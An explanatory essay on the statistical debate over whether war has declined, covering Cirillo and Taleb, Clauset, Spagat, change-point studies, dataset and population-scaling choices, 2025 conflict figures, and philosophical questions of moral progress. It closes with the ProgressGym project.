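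The tail they found is slightly thinner than Clauset's. With the scaled figures, conflicts ten times as deadly are about 23 per cent as frequent. But it is still fat enough to make the theoretical mean infinite, which is impossible, since no war can kill more people than are alive. The standard tools for studying fat tails assume that there is no such limit, so Cirillo and Taleb stretched the scale before using them. If Y is the scaled death toll of a conflict, L the smallest toll in the analysis and H the world population, they replace Y with:

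L − H × log((H − Y) / (H − L))

This barely changes the figure for any war so far. The 228 million for the Second World War becomes about 231 million. On the stretched scale, a war that killed half of humanity, or 3.6 billion people, would count as about 5 billion deaths, one that killed 99 per cent as about 33 billion, and one that killed everybody as infinitely many. Cirillo and Taleb fit a fat-tailed curve to the stretched figures and then convert it back into real deaths, where the limit guarantees a finite average, which they call the shadow mean.

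For conflicts with at least 145,000 scaled deaths, the average recorded toll is 17.7 million and the shadow mean is 36.9 million, about twice as high. The ratio varies with the cut-off and is summarised as at least 1.5. The recorded average is too low because most of the expected deaths come from wars so large and rare that even two thousand years of history may contain none.

This result is fairly robust to bad data. Cirillo and Taleb removed conflicts at random and moved death tolls between their lowest and highest estimates, and the tail stayed about as fat. The weak point is the shape of the curve for the very largest wars, because there are almost none to check it against. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, reports that the curve fits most conflicts well but implies that wars larger than the biggest on record should already have happened. He takes this as a hint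 that one may happen soon. But the curve may instead exaggerate how often such wars happen, in which case the shadow mean is too high. Outsiders had trouble checking the analysis. The economist Michael Spagat (2017), in *Pinker versus Taleb*, complained that Cirillo and Taleb refused to share their data.

A high shadow mean is not evidence about a trend. It implies that war is more dangerous than the average of past wars suggests, which could have been true both before and after 1945. To test for a trend, Cirillo and Taleb examined the timing of wars. They limited this test to the years after 1500, to reduce the problem of wars missing from the record, and found that large conflicts were consistent with a constant rate.

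They also calculated that conflicts with more than 5 million dead began about 93 years apart on average, or about 35 years apart if the tolls are scaled to population. If such conflicts occur at a constant rate, the chance of going sixty years without one is about 52 per cent with the first average and 18 per cent with the second. Taleb's rule of thumb is to wait three times the average gap before announcing a decline, because the chance of so long a wait is only about 5 per cent if the rate hasn't changed. For wars like the two world wars, he says, that means waiting 300 years.

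Cirillo and Taleb write that the data are "not in favor (nor against)" a structural change in violence, which follows from their analysis. But later in the same paper they say that humanity has been "as violent as usual" over the last 500 years, a conclusion their analysis doesn't support.

### When a test cannot see a change

Spagat explains the mistake with a coin. Suppose a fair coin lands heads 250 times in 500 flips. Something then bends it, and the next 50 flips give 35 heads. A test of all 550 flips together doesn't detect the change, because 285 heads is well within the normal range for a fair coin, but it would be wrong to conclude that the coin never changed. Testing the last 50 flips separately makes the change obvious, since a fair coin gives 35 or more heads in 50 flips only about once in 300 attempts.

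Spagat argues that Cirillo and Taleb fitted a model with no trend to the whole record and never directly compared the years before and after the Second World War. Clauset did make that comparison and still could not reject the hypothesis that the process producing wars was unchanged. But Spagat points out that this test strongly favors its starting assumption. If Clauset had started by assuming a modest decline, the same data would not have ruled that out either.

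A statistical test's power is its chance of detecting a real change. Clauset acknowledges that his analysis has low power, because 95 wars include few large ones. For example, suppose that large wars became half as frequent in 1940, and that a researcher knew the exact earlier rate, one every 6.2 years. If the rate had not changed, the researcher would expect 10.4 large wars in 64 years, and could report a significant fall only after counting four or fewer. With the rate halved, the expected number is 5.2, and the researcher would count four or fewer only about 41 per cent of the time, so the test would miss the change more often than not. A real researcher also has to estimate the earlier rate from just nineteen wars, which makes detection even harder.

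Clauset can rule out a dramatic change in the rate of large wars, but not a smaller one. If the rate had fallen to a fifth of its earlier level, five or more large wars would have begun after 1940 only about 6 per cent of the time.

The record is even less informative about wars on the scale of the world wars. Sense About Science USA's *Is the Risk of War Declining?* (2015), also by Spagat, describes a world in which wars with at least 10 million dead happened once a century on average until 1945, and once every five centuries afterwards. Even such an enormous improvement would take hundreds of years to detect from the dates and sizes of wars alone.

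Seventy years without such a war are still some evidence of a lower rate. A gap that long would have about a 50 per cent chance of occurring at the old rate and about an 87 per cent chance at the new one. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should therefore become about 64 per cent confident in the lower one. A war of that size during those seventy years would have shifted their confidence much further the other way, to roughly 80 per cent in the higher rate. This is why Cirillo and Taleb say that claiming a drop in violence takes far more data than claiming a rise. In a model's output, "the evidence slightly favours a decline" would be a reasonable summary of the dates and death tolls, but "war has not declined" and "the long peace is real and lasting" would both go too far.

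Other tests may extract more information from the same wars. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) searched for dates when the statistics shifted and found several, including one around 1950.

### Pinker's reply

Pinker's *Fooled by Belligerence* predates the paper on the 565 conflicts and responds to an earlier essay by Taleb, *The Long Peace is a Statistical Illusion*. Pinker first objects that Taleb attacks claims that *The Better Angels of our Nature* doesn't make. The book opens its chapter on major war with 21 pages on how historians read too much into trends, followed by about a dozen on fat tails. It does not claim that the mean of the distribution of war deaths has changed, and it notes that a power law may have no calculable mean. *After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, quotes a passage from the book in which Pinker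 calls a war with 100 million dead "extremely unlikely" but "not astronomically unlikely".

Pinker's main defence is that the long peace is a fact about the past, not a forecast. Spagat similarly distinguishes a fall in violence from a fall in the risk of violence. A team that has won four games in a row has still won them, even if it was lucky. Pinker is right about this, and Clauset's simulations don't contradict him.

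But Pinker also thinks luck is an unlikely explanation, and decades without a very large war are not enough to show this. He argues that wars between developed states fell so suddenly, essentially to zero, that something must have changed. He adds that conquest of territory had almost disappeared, countries had cut conscription and the share of their income they spent on their armies, and developed states no longer seriously planned wars against one another. He also says that scholars did not invent these explanations after the fact, since many of them made the same observations more than three decades earlier.

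Using this kind of evidence is reasonable. Spagat gives the example of a losing team that starts to win just after hiring a famous coach and several good players. Nobody would forecast its next season from the scores alone. Clauset agrees that substantial evidence exists for forces that make war less likely. He told Nautilus that a model that included who fights, where and why might need less than 100 to 140 years to show a change.

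This evidence also has weaknesses. Clauset points out that the same forces can reverse, as when alliances break up or democracies become autocracies, and that peace among European powers may have been offset by more frequent wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. Some of Pinker's signs, such as the near disappearance of conquest, are also weaker evidence now than when he wrote around 2012, two years before Russia annexed Crimea and a decade before it invaded the rest of Ukraine. The greatest powers have still not fought one another directly.

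Taleb also raises an objection that more evidence of this kind can't answer. He calls it incoherent to say that violence has dropped while leaving open the risk of an extreme war, because extreme wars account for nearly all of average violence. He compares this to calling a man very virtuous except on the day he shot thirty students. Pinker replies that the chance of war can fall while the damage from the worst imaginable war rises, which is why he never claimed the world was safer in every sense.

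The two positions are consistent because one is about the chance of a war and the other is about the expected number of deaths. If the yearly chance of a war between great powers halved, but nuclear weapons made such a war three times as deadly, the expected number of deaths would rise by half. Pinker could then be right that war had become less likely, even though Taleb was right that it had become more dangerous. A user who asks an AI whether the world is "safer from war" could mean either, so the AI would have to say which question it was answering.

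## Why do researchers get opposite answers from the same war data?

Clauset found no lasting change in wars between states, but he first had to decide which wars to include, how to measure their size and where to divide the record. Other researchers made different choices with the same list of wars, or a closely related one, and several found a decline. An AI analyst would face the same decisions.

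### When did the change happen?

Clauset compared the wars before and after the Second World War. In a change-point analysis, the researcher instead tries many possible dates and looks for the one at which the earlier and later wars differ most.

In a 2018 blog post for the University of Oslo, the statistician Nils Lid Hjort described a search for a break in the pattern of the 51 largest wars on Clauset's list. The clearest break came on 7 February 1965, when an attack on Camp Holloway opened the second phase of the Vietnam War. Before then, wars ten times as deadly were about 35 per cent as frequent, and afterwards only about 12 per cent. If Hjort had chosen 1965 before looking at the data, chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1 per cent of the time.

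But Hjort found the date by looking for the largest difference, and a search over many dates can turn up a large difference even in random data. He also ran a test that looks for a break anywhere in the series. The version designed for this kind of change gave a 6 per cent probability of so strong a signal arising by chance, which narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. A more general version missed it by more. Céline Cunen, who carried out the change-point analysis, cautioned that the 1965 result was not "bomb-proof" (Røsjø, 2018, *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*).

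When Hjort splits the wars between states at 1965 and fits a separate power law to each period, the exponents are 1.45 and 1.93. The difference nearly disappears if the split is at 1945, where Spagat and van Weezel (2018), in *On the Decline of War*, found exponents of 1.54 and 1.55. Moving the split from 1965 to 1945 shifts the Korean War, one of the deadliest since 1945, from the earlier period to the later one.

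The Oslo team then modelled the sizes of all 95 wars, including the 44 that are too small to fit the power law, in *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020). The most likely change point moved to 1950. In his blog post, Hjort had estimated that the median war killed about 11,800 people in battle before 1945 and about 5,300 afterwards, a difference that an analysis of only the largest wars would partly miss. Hjort told Apollon, a University of Oslo magazine, that the break could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War, although he still saw a clear difference between the earlier and later wars.

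Fagan and colleagues allowed for more than one break. Their program orders the wars by starting date and divides them into segments, each with its own distribution of sizes. A penalty for each extra segment stops the program from treating every cluster of large wars as a new era, so the result depends on how the researcher sets that penalty. In trials on simulated wars, one method usually located real breaks more accurately but reported many false ones when nothing had changed. A second method was better at recognising an unchanging series, so the team placed most trust in breaks that both methods found.

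They found changes around 1910 and 1950 whether or not they divided deaths by world population. They also found changes around the 1830s and 1994, though the exact set varied with the data. In the raw Correlates of War figures, which for this analysis included civil and colonial wars, the only changes came just before the First World War and just after the Second. Dividing by population added possible changes in 1883 and 1994. Using a separate list compiled by the political scientist Kristian Gleditsch, they found another in the mid-1930s.

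If wars became deadlier around 1910 and less deadly around 1950, the second change may only have returned them to nineteenth-century levels. Fagan and colleagues call the years from 1910 to 1950 the "great violence", a phrase they borrow from Clauset. Their method ignores the gaps between wars, so it can detect a change in how large wars are but not in how often they begin.

### Counting the wars above a given size

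Spagat and van Weezel used a simpler test than Clauset, who had asked whether a single curve, fitted to the largest wars, could describe both periods. They picked a size, worked out what share of the wars up to 1945 were at least that large, and asked how surprising the number of such wars after 1945 would be if the share had stayed the same. They then repeated the calculation for other sizes.

Gleditsch's list contains 362 wars that began between 1816 and 1945, and the two world wars are by far the largest. If every later war had the same 2-in-362 chance of growing as large as the First World War, there would be about a 31 per cent chance that none of the 212 wars from 1946 to 2007 did so. On its own, the absence of a third world war is weak evidence that such large wars have become less likely, as Clauset also found.

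For somewhat smaller wars, the answer depends on which wars are counted, how their size is measured, and which year is tested as the break. Spagat and van Weezel included civil wars, which raised the total from Clauset's 95 wars to 574, and divided deaths by world population. With the break at 1945, the evidence leaned towards a decline but fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance. With the break at 1950, they could reject the hypothesis of no change for a wide range of war sizes.

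Moving the break from 1945 to 1950 makes such a difference because the Korean War and the last phase of the Chinese Civil War both began in those five years. Both are among the eight largest wars on the list relative to world population, and a 1950 break puts all eight in the earlier period. About two-thirds of all the wars had begun by 1950. If a war's size were unrelated to its date, the chance that all eight would come from the first two-thirds of the list would be about 4 per cent. That is some evidence of a change, but it would be stronger if someone had chosen 1950 before seeing when the large wars began.

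Spagat and colleagues later offered a historical reason for choosing 1950, citing historians who, decades earlier, had described the Korean War as a turning point. North Korea tried to conquer the South, American-led forces then tried to conquer the North, and both attempts failed with terrible losses. According to these historians, the great powers learned from the war that they had to keep their conflicts limited, even though it also set off an arms race. The historians were not trying to explain a statistical result, so their work gives some independent support for 1950. But there are also historical reasons for choosing 1945, which gives different results.

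### Deaths, or deaths per head?

Dividing by world population affects the answer even more than the date does. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (van Weezel, 2020) shows this most clearly, using 570 wars between 1816 and 2007 from Gleditsch's list. The paper tests many possible break dates and a range of war sizes. For each combination, it estimates the probability that wars of at least that size became a smaller share of all wars after that date, then averages the probabilities for each date.

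The average never rose above 0.37 with raw deaths, but with deaths divided by world population it passed 0.66 for breaks from 1940 onwards and was highest for 1947. Van Weezel treats 0.66 as the threshold for a likely decline, following guidance written for climate scientists. The two analyses used the same wars and the same method, and differed only in the unit of measurement.

The raw average would be about 0.44 if nothing had changed, so a figure of 0.37 does not mean that war probably became worse. The baseline is below 0.5 because one of the nine sizes in the average is 1,000 deaths, the minimum for inclusion on the list. Every war reaches that size in both periods, so it always contributes a probability of zero, while the other eight sizes would each give about 0.5 if nothing had changed. Van Weezel therefore concludes that the raw data give no convincing evidence of a decline and no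 sign of a deterioration.

Van Weezel's method is also less likely to detect a decline than a direct comparison of the two periods, because it compares the earlier wars with the earlier and later wars combined. Suppose that 10 per cent of 370 earlier wars exceeded some size, but only 5 per cent of 200 later wars did. A direct comparison would put the probability of a decline at about 99 per cent, while his method would put it at about 82 per cent.

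Whether to divide war deaths by population depends partly on what the user wants to know. Spagat and colleagues compare war with murder. In 2018 India had more than twelve times as many homicides as El Salvador, but its homicide rate was less than a sixteenth as high. The rate is a better guide to how dangerous each country is, while the count shows how many people were killed.

Critics argue that a falling share of people killed in war is little comfort if the number killed stays high or rises. Fagan and colleagues attribute this objection to Robert Epstein, who reviewed Pinker's book, and to Cirillo and Taleb. Braumoeller preferred raw figures for a different reason. He considered them more relevant to how prone people are to war, since population growth in countries at peace makes every war look smaller relative to world population without making the countries that fight any less warlike.

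War deaths also may not grow in proportion to population. Van Weezel notes that army size is strongly linked to the number of deaths, citing a 2017 study by Oka and colleagues, *Population is the main driver of war group size and conflict casualties*. But armies need not grow as fast as populations. If a population doubles while its army and its war deaths grow by half, deaths per head fall by a quarter, even though each soldier faces the same danger. Van Weezel also mentions research showing that armies grew from 1859, as railways made it easier to mobilise troops, and shrank after 1970, as guided missiles improved. A fall in deaths per head could therefore reflect changes in how states fight as well as in how willing they are to fight.

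Richardson, who first proposed the power law for wars, considered a similar problem for the number of wars. Spagat and colleagues report that, in his theoretical model, the number of wars would grow as population to the power 0.57 if people stayed equally warlike. World population grew about 4.8-fold between 1850 and 2000, so under this model there would be about 2.4 times as many wars, and half as many per head, with no change in behaviour. A constant number of wars would therefore be a sign of progress, and Richardson cautiously interpreted his own data that way.

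A researcher who uses raw totals to measure how warlike people are assumes that a larger population should produce no additional war, while one who divides by population assumes that war should grow in exact proportion to population. Richardson's exponent lies between the two, but it comes from a theory, not a measurement. Dividing by population is correct, and needs no such assumption, for the narrower question of an average person's risk of dying in battle.

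### Which wars are on the list?

Clauset's list also leaves out many wars fought outside Europe. Before 1920, a country qualified for the Correlates of War only if, in practice, it had diplomatic relations with Britain and France. Spagat and colleagues point out that the list therefore has no wars between states in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa from 1816 to 1913, and omits the Opium Wars in China. They used a newer dataset, Project Mars, which covers 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011, including wars in which one side was not a recognised state. The table compares the nineteenth century with the period after 1950 in each dataset.

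| Nineteenth century compared with after 1950 | Correlates of War (between states) | Project Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Wars starting per year | about half as many | nearly twice as many |
| Battle deaths per year | just under a third | a little over two-thirds |
| Battle deaths per year, relative to population | slightly fewer | more than twice as many |

The Correlates of War figures show the nineteenth century as more peaceful on all three measures: number of wars, risk of death in battle, and total deaths. The Project Mars figures show more wars and a higher risk of death in battle for that century, but still fewer total deaths. An AI that downloaded only the Correlates of War, the more familiar dataset, could calculate everything correctly and still miss that the first two results reverse under Project Mars.

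The fall in the number of wars recorded in Project Mars is too large to be plausibly due to chance. About 1.34 wars began each year between 1800 and 1950. At that rate, about 82 would have begun in the 61 years to 2011, but only 49 did. The probability of so few at the earlier rate is less than 1 in 10,000. For wars above the median size of 4,178 deaths, Spagat and colleagues would have expected about 40 at the earlier rate but counted 28, and the probability of so few is about 3 per cent. For much larger wars, the raw figures show no significant fall, partly because there are too few such wars for the test to detect one.

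Project Mars, however, includes only conventional wars, in which organised forces meet in direct battle. If rebels increasingly avoid such battles, the number of conventional wars could fall while other wars become more common. Spagat and colleagues know of no purely unconventional war deadly enough to rank among the ten largest. Leaving out unconventional wars is therefore less serious for total deaths than for the number of wars, since most wars are small.

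### Deaths, wars or decisions to fight

Even with a perfect list of wars, researchers would have to choose what to count. Death tolls depend on medicine as well as fighting, and the political scientist Tanisha Fazal argues that better treatment can keep a war off a list that requires 1,000 battle deaths. Spagat and colleagues accept this for richer countries but say that saving soldiers' lives is part of the decline in war deaths, not an argument against it. They are right if the question is how many people war kills, but Fazal's objection still applies to how often states fight.

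Braumoeller wanted to measure how willing states are to risk war, so he looked at how often they start conflicts. *Is War Disappearing?*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains his approach. For each year, he divides the number of conflicts that begin by the number of opportunities for conflict:

rate of initiation = conflicts started / opportunities to fight

An opportunity is a pair of states that could realistically fight each other. How researchers count these pairs affects the conflict rate because the number of states has grown so much. Fifty states form 1,225 pairs, while 200 form 19,900, about sixteen times as many. If conflicts rose fourfold as the number of states grew from 50 to 200, the rate per pair would fall by about three-quarters. But most states can't reach most others. If a researcher counted only pairs of neighbours, and each state had about five neighbours throughout,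 opportunities would also rise fourfold and the rate would not change.

Braumoeller's numerator, a count of initiations, has advantages over a death toll. In the chapter *Reasons for Skepticism, Part II* of *Only the Dead* (2019), he argues that nobody can know how deadly a war will be before it starts. One enormous war can also dominate a series of death tolls, but it adds only one to a count of initiations. However, this count gives a border clash the same weight as the start of a world war. Braumoeller ran his analysis both with and without threats and shows of force.

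Braumoeller found a decline only at the end of the Cold War, and he told 80,000 Hours that warfare may even have increased before then. Spagat and colleagues found a fall after 1950, but the two results don't contradict each other, because Spagat's team counted conventional wars with at least 500 battle deaths, whereas Braumoeller included much smaller clashes and adjusted for the number of states able to fight. In the same interview, Braumoeller said that Pinker had taken a graph of declining war from an unpublished conference paper, and that it was the only one of the paper's six graphs to show a decline.

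### The figures for 2025

The latest conflict data show how much a headline depends on the measure. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (*UCDP*, 2026) recorded 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most in records going back to 1946. Eight were between states, also a record, up from two in 2023. Thirteen were deadly enough to count as wars, the most since 1992. About 244,600 people died in organised violence of all kinds.

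That total includes more than the battle deaths in the 65 conflicts, which Rustad (2026) puts at about 153,000 in *Conflict Trends*, a report for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). It also includes 76,500 people killed in one-sided attacks on civilians, mainly in Sudan, and about 14,500 killed in fighting between groups such as drug cartels.

Total deaths in organised violence rose in 2025 from about 187,000 in 2024, according to OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026). Deaths in one-sided attacks rose by more than the total did, from 14,200 to 76,500, according to PRIO's *Conflict trends*, so all other deaths together must have fallen slightly. The number of soldiers and civilians killed in battle therefore probably did not rise, even though more people died in organised violence overall.

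Someone relying on older figures could reach the opposite conclusion. A report posted on ReliefWeb in 2025 put battle deaths in 2024 at about 129,000, and the 2025 figure is 19 per cent higher than that. Rustad now ranks 2024 above 2025, so the programme has apparently raised its estimate for 2024 by at least 24,000. A model that used the first figure published for each year would find an increase that does not appear in the revised series.

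The choice of baseline matters just as much. *The Peace That Never Came*, a personal website that uses the Uppsala data, gives 52,610 battle deaths for 2019 and 276,893 for 2022. By its figures, battle deaths in 2025 were nearly three times as high as in 2019 but about 45 per cent lower than in 2022. The fall is much larger when the baseline is the Second World War. Based on the Correlates of War total, about 120 of every 100,000 people in the world died in battle each year of that war, compared with about 2 per 100,000 in 2025.

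News reports can also get the rankings wrong. OPB called the 2025 total the highest since 1994, but Uppsala University called it the second highest since the 1994 Rwandan genocide. Rustad ranks it third since the Cold War. Uppsala's and Rustad's rankings agree if Rustad counts 1994, but OPB's is wrong.

A few bad years do not settle the statistical dispute. The record number of conflicts is a raw count, not adjusted for there being far more states than in 1946, and the Uppsala data include conflicts with as few as 25 deaths in a year. But the recent figures matter for the studies that found a decline, because their data end between 2003 and 2011. Spagat and colleagues calculated how many wars in the following twenty years would weaken their result. Using the lowest estimates of raw deaths, they found that four wars in the top quarter by size would make the decline since 1950 statistically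 insignificant. They thought the war in Ukraine was almost certainly one such war.

### Where the experts stand

In her review of the research, *Is War in Decline?*, Fazal concludes that wars between great powers have declined since 1945, but that war in general has not necessarily declined. Popular accounts often combine the two trends. Her conclusion fits the evidence better than a simple yes or no, because the case for a general decline depends heavily on the dataset and the denominator.

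Researchers also disagree about when wars between great powers began to decline. Gat dates the change to 1815, when the first of his three long periods of peace began. Spagat's working paper *Great Power Warfare and the Decline of War Question* (2025) examines great-power wars in Western Europe since 1495 and finds evidence of a sustained fall in their frequency that began well before 1945. If so, nuclear weapons cannot fully explain the decline. Spagat warns against extending this result, which covers one region and one type of war, to the rest of the world.

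Researchers still disagree on the wider question, so a model would be wrong to present either answer as the consensus. In June 2025 the Journal of Strategic Studies published *Is the decline of war a delusion?* (Gartzke, Spagat and colleagues, 2025), a 62-page exchange about an article by Gat. Its sixteen authors include Meredith Sarkees, who co-wrote the standard guide to the Correlates of War data.

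The two sides still agree on a good deal. Spagat and colleagues say the leading critics do not dispute that battle deaths have fallen since the Second World War. The critics question whether the underlying risk has fallen too. Both sides accept that the sizes of wars are fat-tailed, and that there is too little evidence to say with confidence whether a war on the scale of the world wars has become less likely. Spagat and van Weezel also say their results do not refute Clauset's, because wars can become smaller relative to population while the pattern of raw death tolls stays the same.

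Nobody in the debate claims that another enormous war is impossible. Spagat and van Weezel say that everyone considers the probability very small, but Clauset forecasts a 43 per cent chance over a century if nothing has changed.

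## Would a fall in violence show moral progress?

Even if every researcher agreed that people kill one another less often than they used to, it would not follow that humanity has become morally better. An AI that moved from the trend claim to the moral verdict would be relying on an argument like this:

1. People kill one another less often than they used to.
2. They do so because they behave better, not only because something stops them or saves their victims.
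3. The number of people killed, as a total or as a share of the population, is a good measure of how badly people treat one another.
4. The count covers everyone whose suffering matters.
5. The values that make this change look like an improvement are sound, and not just the ones we happen to hold.
6. Therefore people have become morally better.

The number of these premises an AI needs depends on the definition of progress it uses. In *Is There Progress in Morality?* (2002), the philosopher Dale Jamieson gives a qualified yes, defining moral progress as a later state of affairs being better than an earlier one, or right actions becoming more common. An AI needs no premise about motives if it concludes only that the world is better because fewer people are murdered. The philosopher Federico Bina considers Jamieson's definition too minimal and distinguishes morally desirable change from progress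 in morality itself. A new antibiotic that saves stabbing victims is a desirable change but doesn't make anyone more moral.

Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, argue that moral progress takes several forms and that no single one underlies the rest. These forms include better compliance with valid moral norms and better motivation. They treat their list as provisional because people have often been wrong about morality and the causes of those errors persist.

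### Better people or better police?

Buchanan and Powell distinguish complying with a moral norm from merely conforming to it. Someone who spares an enemy because he thinks killing is wrong complies with the norm, while someone who spares him because the police are near conforms to it. The homicide rate is the same in either case.

Killing can decline without any change of motive. A state can suppress it, as one apparently did among the !Kung. Trade gives people a reason to keep foreigners alive as customers, and nuclear weapons can deter governments from attacking one another. Surgeons save victims whose attackers meant to kill them.

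Cruelty by the state is better evidence about motives, because no police force was stopping kings and judges from torturing people. Buchanan and Powell retell a letter, quoted by Alexis de Tocqueville, that a French aristocrat wrote to her daughter before the Revolution. She writes at first as a caring grandmother, then turns to a tax protest in the village next to the family's estate. The authorities had broken the leader on the wheel and hanged thirteen others. She approved because she thought the example would teach people to respect governors and their wives and not to throw stones in their gardens.

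Fear of punishment can't easily explain why rulers gave up such executions, since they were the ones doing the punishing. They may have had selfish reasons, such as finding prisons more useful, but a change in what people could bear to inflict or watch is also a plausible explanation. Tocqueville thought that this degree of callousness depended on extreme inequality. If he was right, people's feelings changed because their circumstances had changed first.

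A fall in violence could reflect real concern for others and still be reversible. Buchanan and Powell call concern for outsiders a "luxury good" that becomes widespread and stable only in favourable conditions, and they expect it to erode if harsh conditions return.

Some philosophers would put less weight on motives. Sauer (2019), in *Butchering Benevolence*, recommends institutions that bypass the limits of human psychology rather than trying to stretch them. According to a summary reposted by Grilo (2026), in *Beyond the Expanding Circle*, a 2026 paper by Rafael Ruiz also counts institutions that make good conduct reliable as part of moral progress. On this view, an honest police force is a moral achievement, so a fall in murder caused by policing could still be moral progress. This is persuasive for courts and police that people have good reason to accept. But a dictatorship can also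 suppress murder by terrifying everybody, so the AI would need to know which kind of institution was responsible.

### The deaths that happened and the deaths people risked

Counting deaths can also give the wrong verdict when people have become able to kill on a far larger scale. Suppose that in an earlier age wars kill 500,000 people a year, and nobody has weapons that could kill many more. In a later age, ordinary wars kill only 100,000 people a year, but there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a nuclear war that would kill 2 billion.

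| | Earlier age | Later age |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in a year without nuclear war | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Expected deaths a year from nuclear war | 0 | 2,000,000 |
| Total expected deaths a year | 500,000 | 2,100,000 |

The later age has about a 92 per cent chance of getting through eighty years without a nuclear war. If it does, its historians will correctly report that war deaths fell by 80 per cent, even though expected deaths more than quadrupled.

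If the yearly chance of nuclear war were below 1 in 5,000, expected deaths would be lower in the later age too. But eighty years without a nuclear war is little evidence for the lower risk over the higher one, because such a period has a 98 per cent chance at the lower risk and a 92 per cent chance at the higher one.

We should count the deaths that happened to learn how people's lives have gone, but to judge how responsibly people have behaved, we should also count the risks they took. We blame a drunk driver even if he gets home without hitting anyone. A claim that humanity has become morally better is at least partly about behaviour, so it must account for the risk of nuclear war.

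How peace is kept also matters. Buchanan and Powell use the term "meta-moral progress" for achieving moral improvements by increasingly moral means. They contrast the abolition of slavery in the British Empire, which they say came without bloodshed, with abolition in the United States, which took a civil war that killed around 700,000 combatants. The contrast is overstated, since hundreds of enslaved people died in Jamaica's revolt of 1831 and the executions that followed. But the principle is reasonable, and it applies to deterrence. A peace that depends on threatening to kill millions of civilians is a smaller moral achievement than one that depends on trust, even if equally few people die.

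### Whose suffering counts?

Pinker says that he concentrates on violence against sentient beings, which on most views includes many animals. Slaughterhouses now kill tens of billions of land animals a year, far more than in 1945. Suppose they kill 50 billion, and an animal's death matters one ten-thousandth as much as a person's. Those deaths would then count as much as 5 million human deaths a year, about twenty times the number of people who died in organised violence in 2025. A reader who gives animals no moral weight would add nothing to the human toll. The weight given to animals could therefore reverse the verdict on moral progress, and no dataset of wars can show which weight is right.

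Pinker replies that several of the areas his critics mention have improved too. His Rights Revolutions, for example, include a decline in violence against animals. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks he overlooked those areas. But although more people may object to cruelty to animals, and fewer may commit it themselves, farming kills more animals than ever.

Pinker can point out that governments have largely abandoned judicial torture and execution for minor crimes, a real improvement in how they treat people they convict. But the United States now has a lower homicide rate than in 1970 and several times as many people behind bars. If part of the fall in homicide came from locking up people who would otherwise have killed, a count of homicides includes that benefit but leaves out the years of confinement. To reach a moral verdict, someone would have to decide how many years in prison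 are acceptable to prevent one death, and whether the prisoners deserved them.

Micale complains that Pinker leaves out colonial harm, but including it would strengthen the case that violence fell after 1950. Most of Europe's colonial wars took place before then, so adding their victims makes the earlier period look more violent. Project Mars, which includes more wars outside Europe, makes the nineteenth century look more violent in this way. The omission is a bigger problem for the claim that Europeans were becoming humane in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, because they were conquering much of Africa and Asia while they were abolishing torture at home.

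In one popular account of moral progress, the "expanding circle" associated with the philosopher Peter Singer, people make progress by caring about a wider group of beings. Ruiz argues that this can't be the dominant theory, though he accepts that inclusion is one important part of progress (his paper is summarised in LSE's *Beyond the Expanding Circle*, 2026). An AI that measured progress only by who receives moral concern could miss whether people act on that concern.

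### Would any age see a path leading to itself?

People who share the values of their own time will naturally think that earlier ages were further from the truth. In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) imagines a sceptic who says this is almost true by definition. Someone who grew up in ancient Sparta and accepted its warrior values would think modern societies had gone wrong.

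Schwitzgebel describes a culture's values with 26 numbers, each between −1 and +1, to make the worry testable. A society that prized racial equality might score +0.8 for that value, while one that thought people should favour their own race might score −0.3. The numbers drift with no preferred direction under his Random Walk Theory, whereas under his Arc of History Theory they tend to move, slowly and with setbacks, towards the objectively best values.

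Random drift in values can look like progress to people at the end of it. In a simple random walk, the typical distance between two points grows with the square root of the number of steps between them. If each century is one step, values nine centuries ago will typically be about three times as far from ours as values one century ago, as long as the ends of the scale don't limit the drift. Anyone who treats present values as correct will see values moving unevenly toward the truth over those centuries. People nine centuries from now who judged by their own values would see the same pattern, even if those values had drifted far from ours.

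Schwitzgebel proposes two signs that would favour the Arc of History. The first is that some values are "magnetic", meaning that societies that reach them tend to stay near them or return. The second is that trends run in the same direction in many cultures. He suggests surveying moral values across many societies over centuries or millennia, and prefers comparisons between cultures because a trend within one culture can have inertia. A commenter on his blog similarly argued that a random walk with momentum would look like an arc even though its direction was random.

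Even a positive result would show only that values converge, not that they converge on the truth. The philosopher Francois Kammerer suggested to Schwitzgebel that history might have a long-term direction that isn't moral, with capitalism spreading the values that suit it. Conquest could also make values converge. If an empire imposes its values on twenty societies, a survey will show twenty cultures moving in the same direction, but they are not twenty independent pieces of evidence.

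Buchanan and Powell propose a partial solution, which is to examine how people reached a moral belief as well as what they believe. They trust a judgement more when those who make it have accurate information, hear opposing views and deal with one another as equals. Drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, they argue that people who benefit from an unjust arrangement tend to misjudge its victims. If a society bars women from education, for example, few women will show the abilities that education develops, and people may take this as proof that women lack them.

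A sceptic can object that equality is a modern value, so using it to certify modern judgements is circular. This objection has some force against the requirement that people deal with one another as equals, but much less against the requirement for accurate information. People who excluded women because they believed women could not do advanced work were factually mistaken, and so were wrong by their own standards. Moral changes that came from correcting such mistakes are therefore the safest examples of progress. A fall in the homicide rate cannot be counted among them without evidence of why it happened.

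### ProgressGym and the direction of history

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym*, a set of models and tests to help AI systems learn how human values change. They worried about value lock-in, in which AI systems absorb the moral mistakes of their time and repeat them to huge numbers of users, making those mistakes harder to correct. For example, a chatbot trained on the opinions of a slave-owning society might have defended slavery.

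The team collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, including books, newspapers and legal documents. For each of the nine centuries, they further trained two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 model on that century's text. The resulting 18 models stand in for people of the past. The team then used 5,104 moral questions to score each model on 19 values, such as loyalty, fairness and avoiding harm, and measured how similar the models' scores were.

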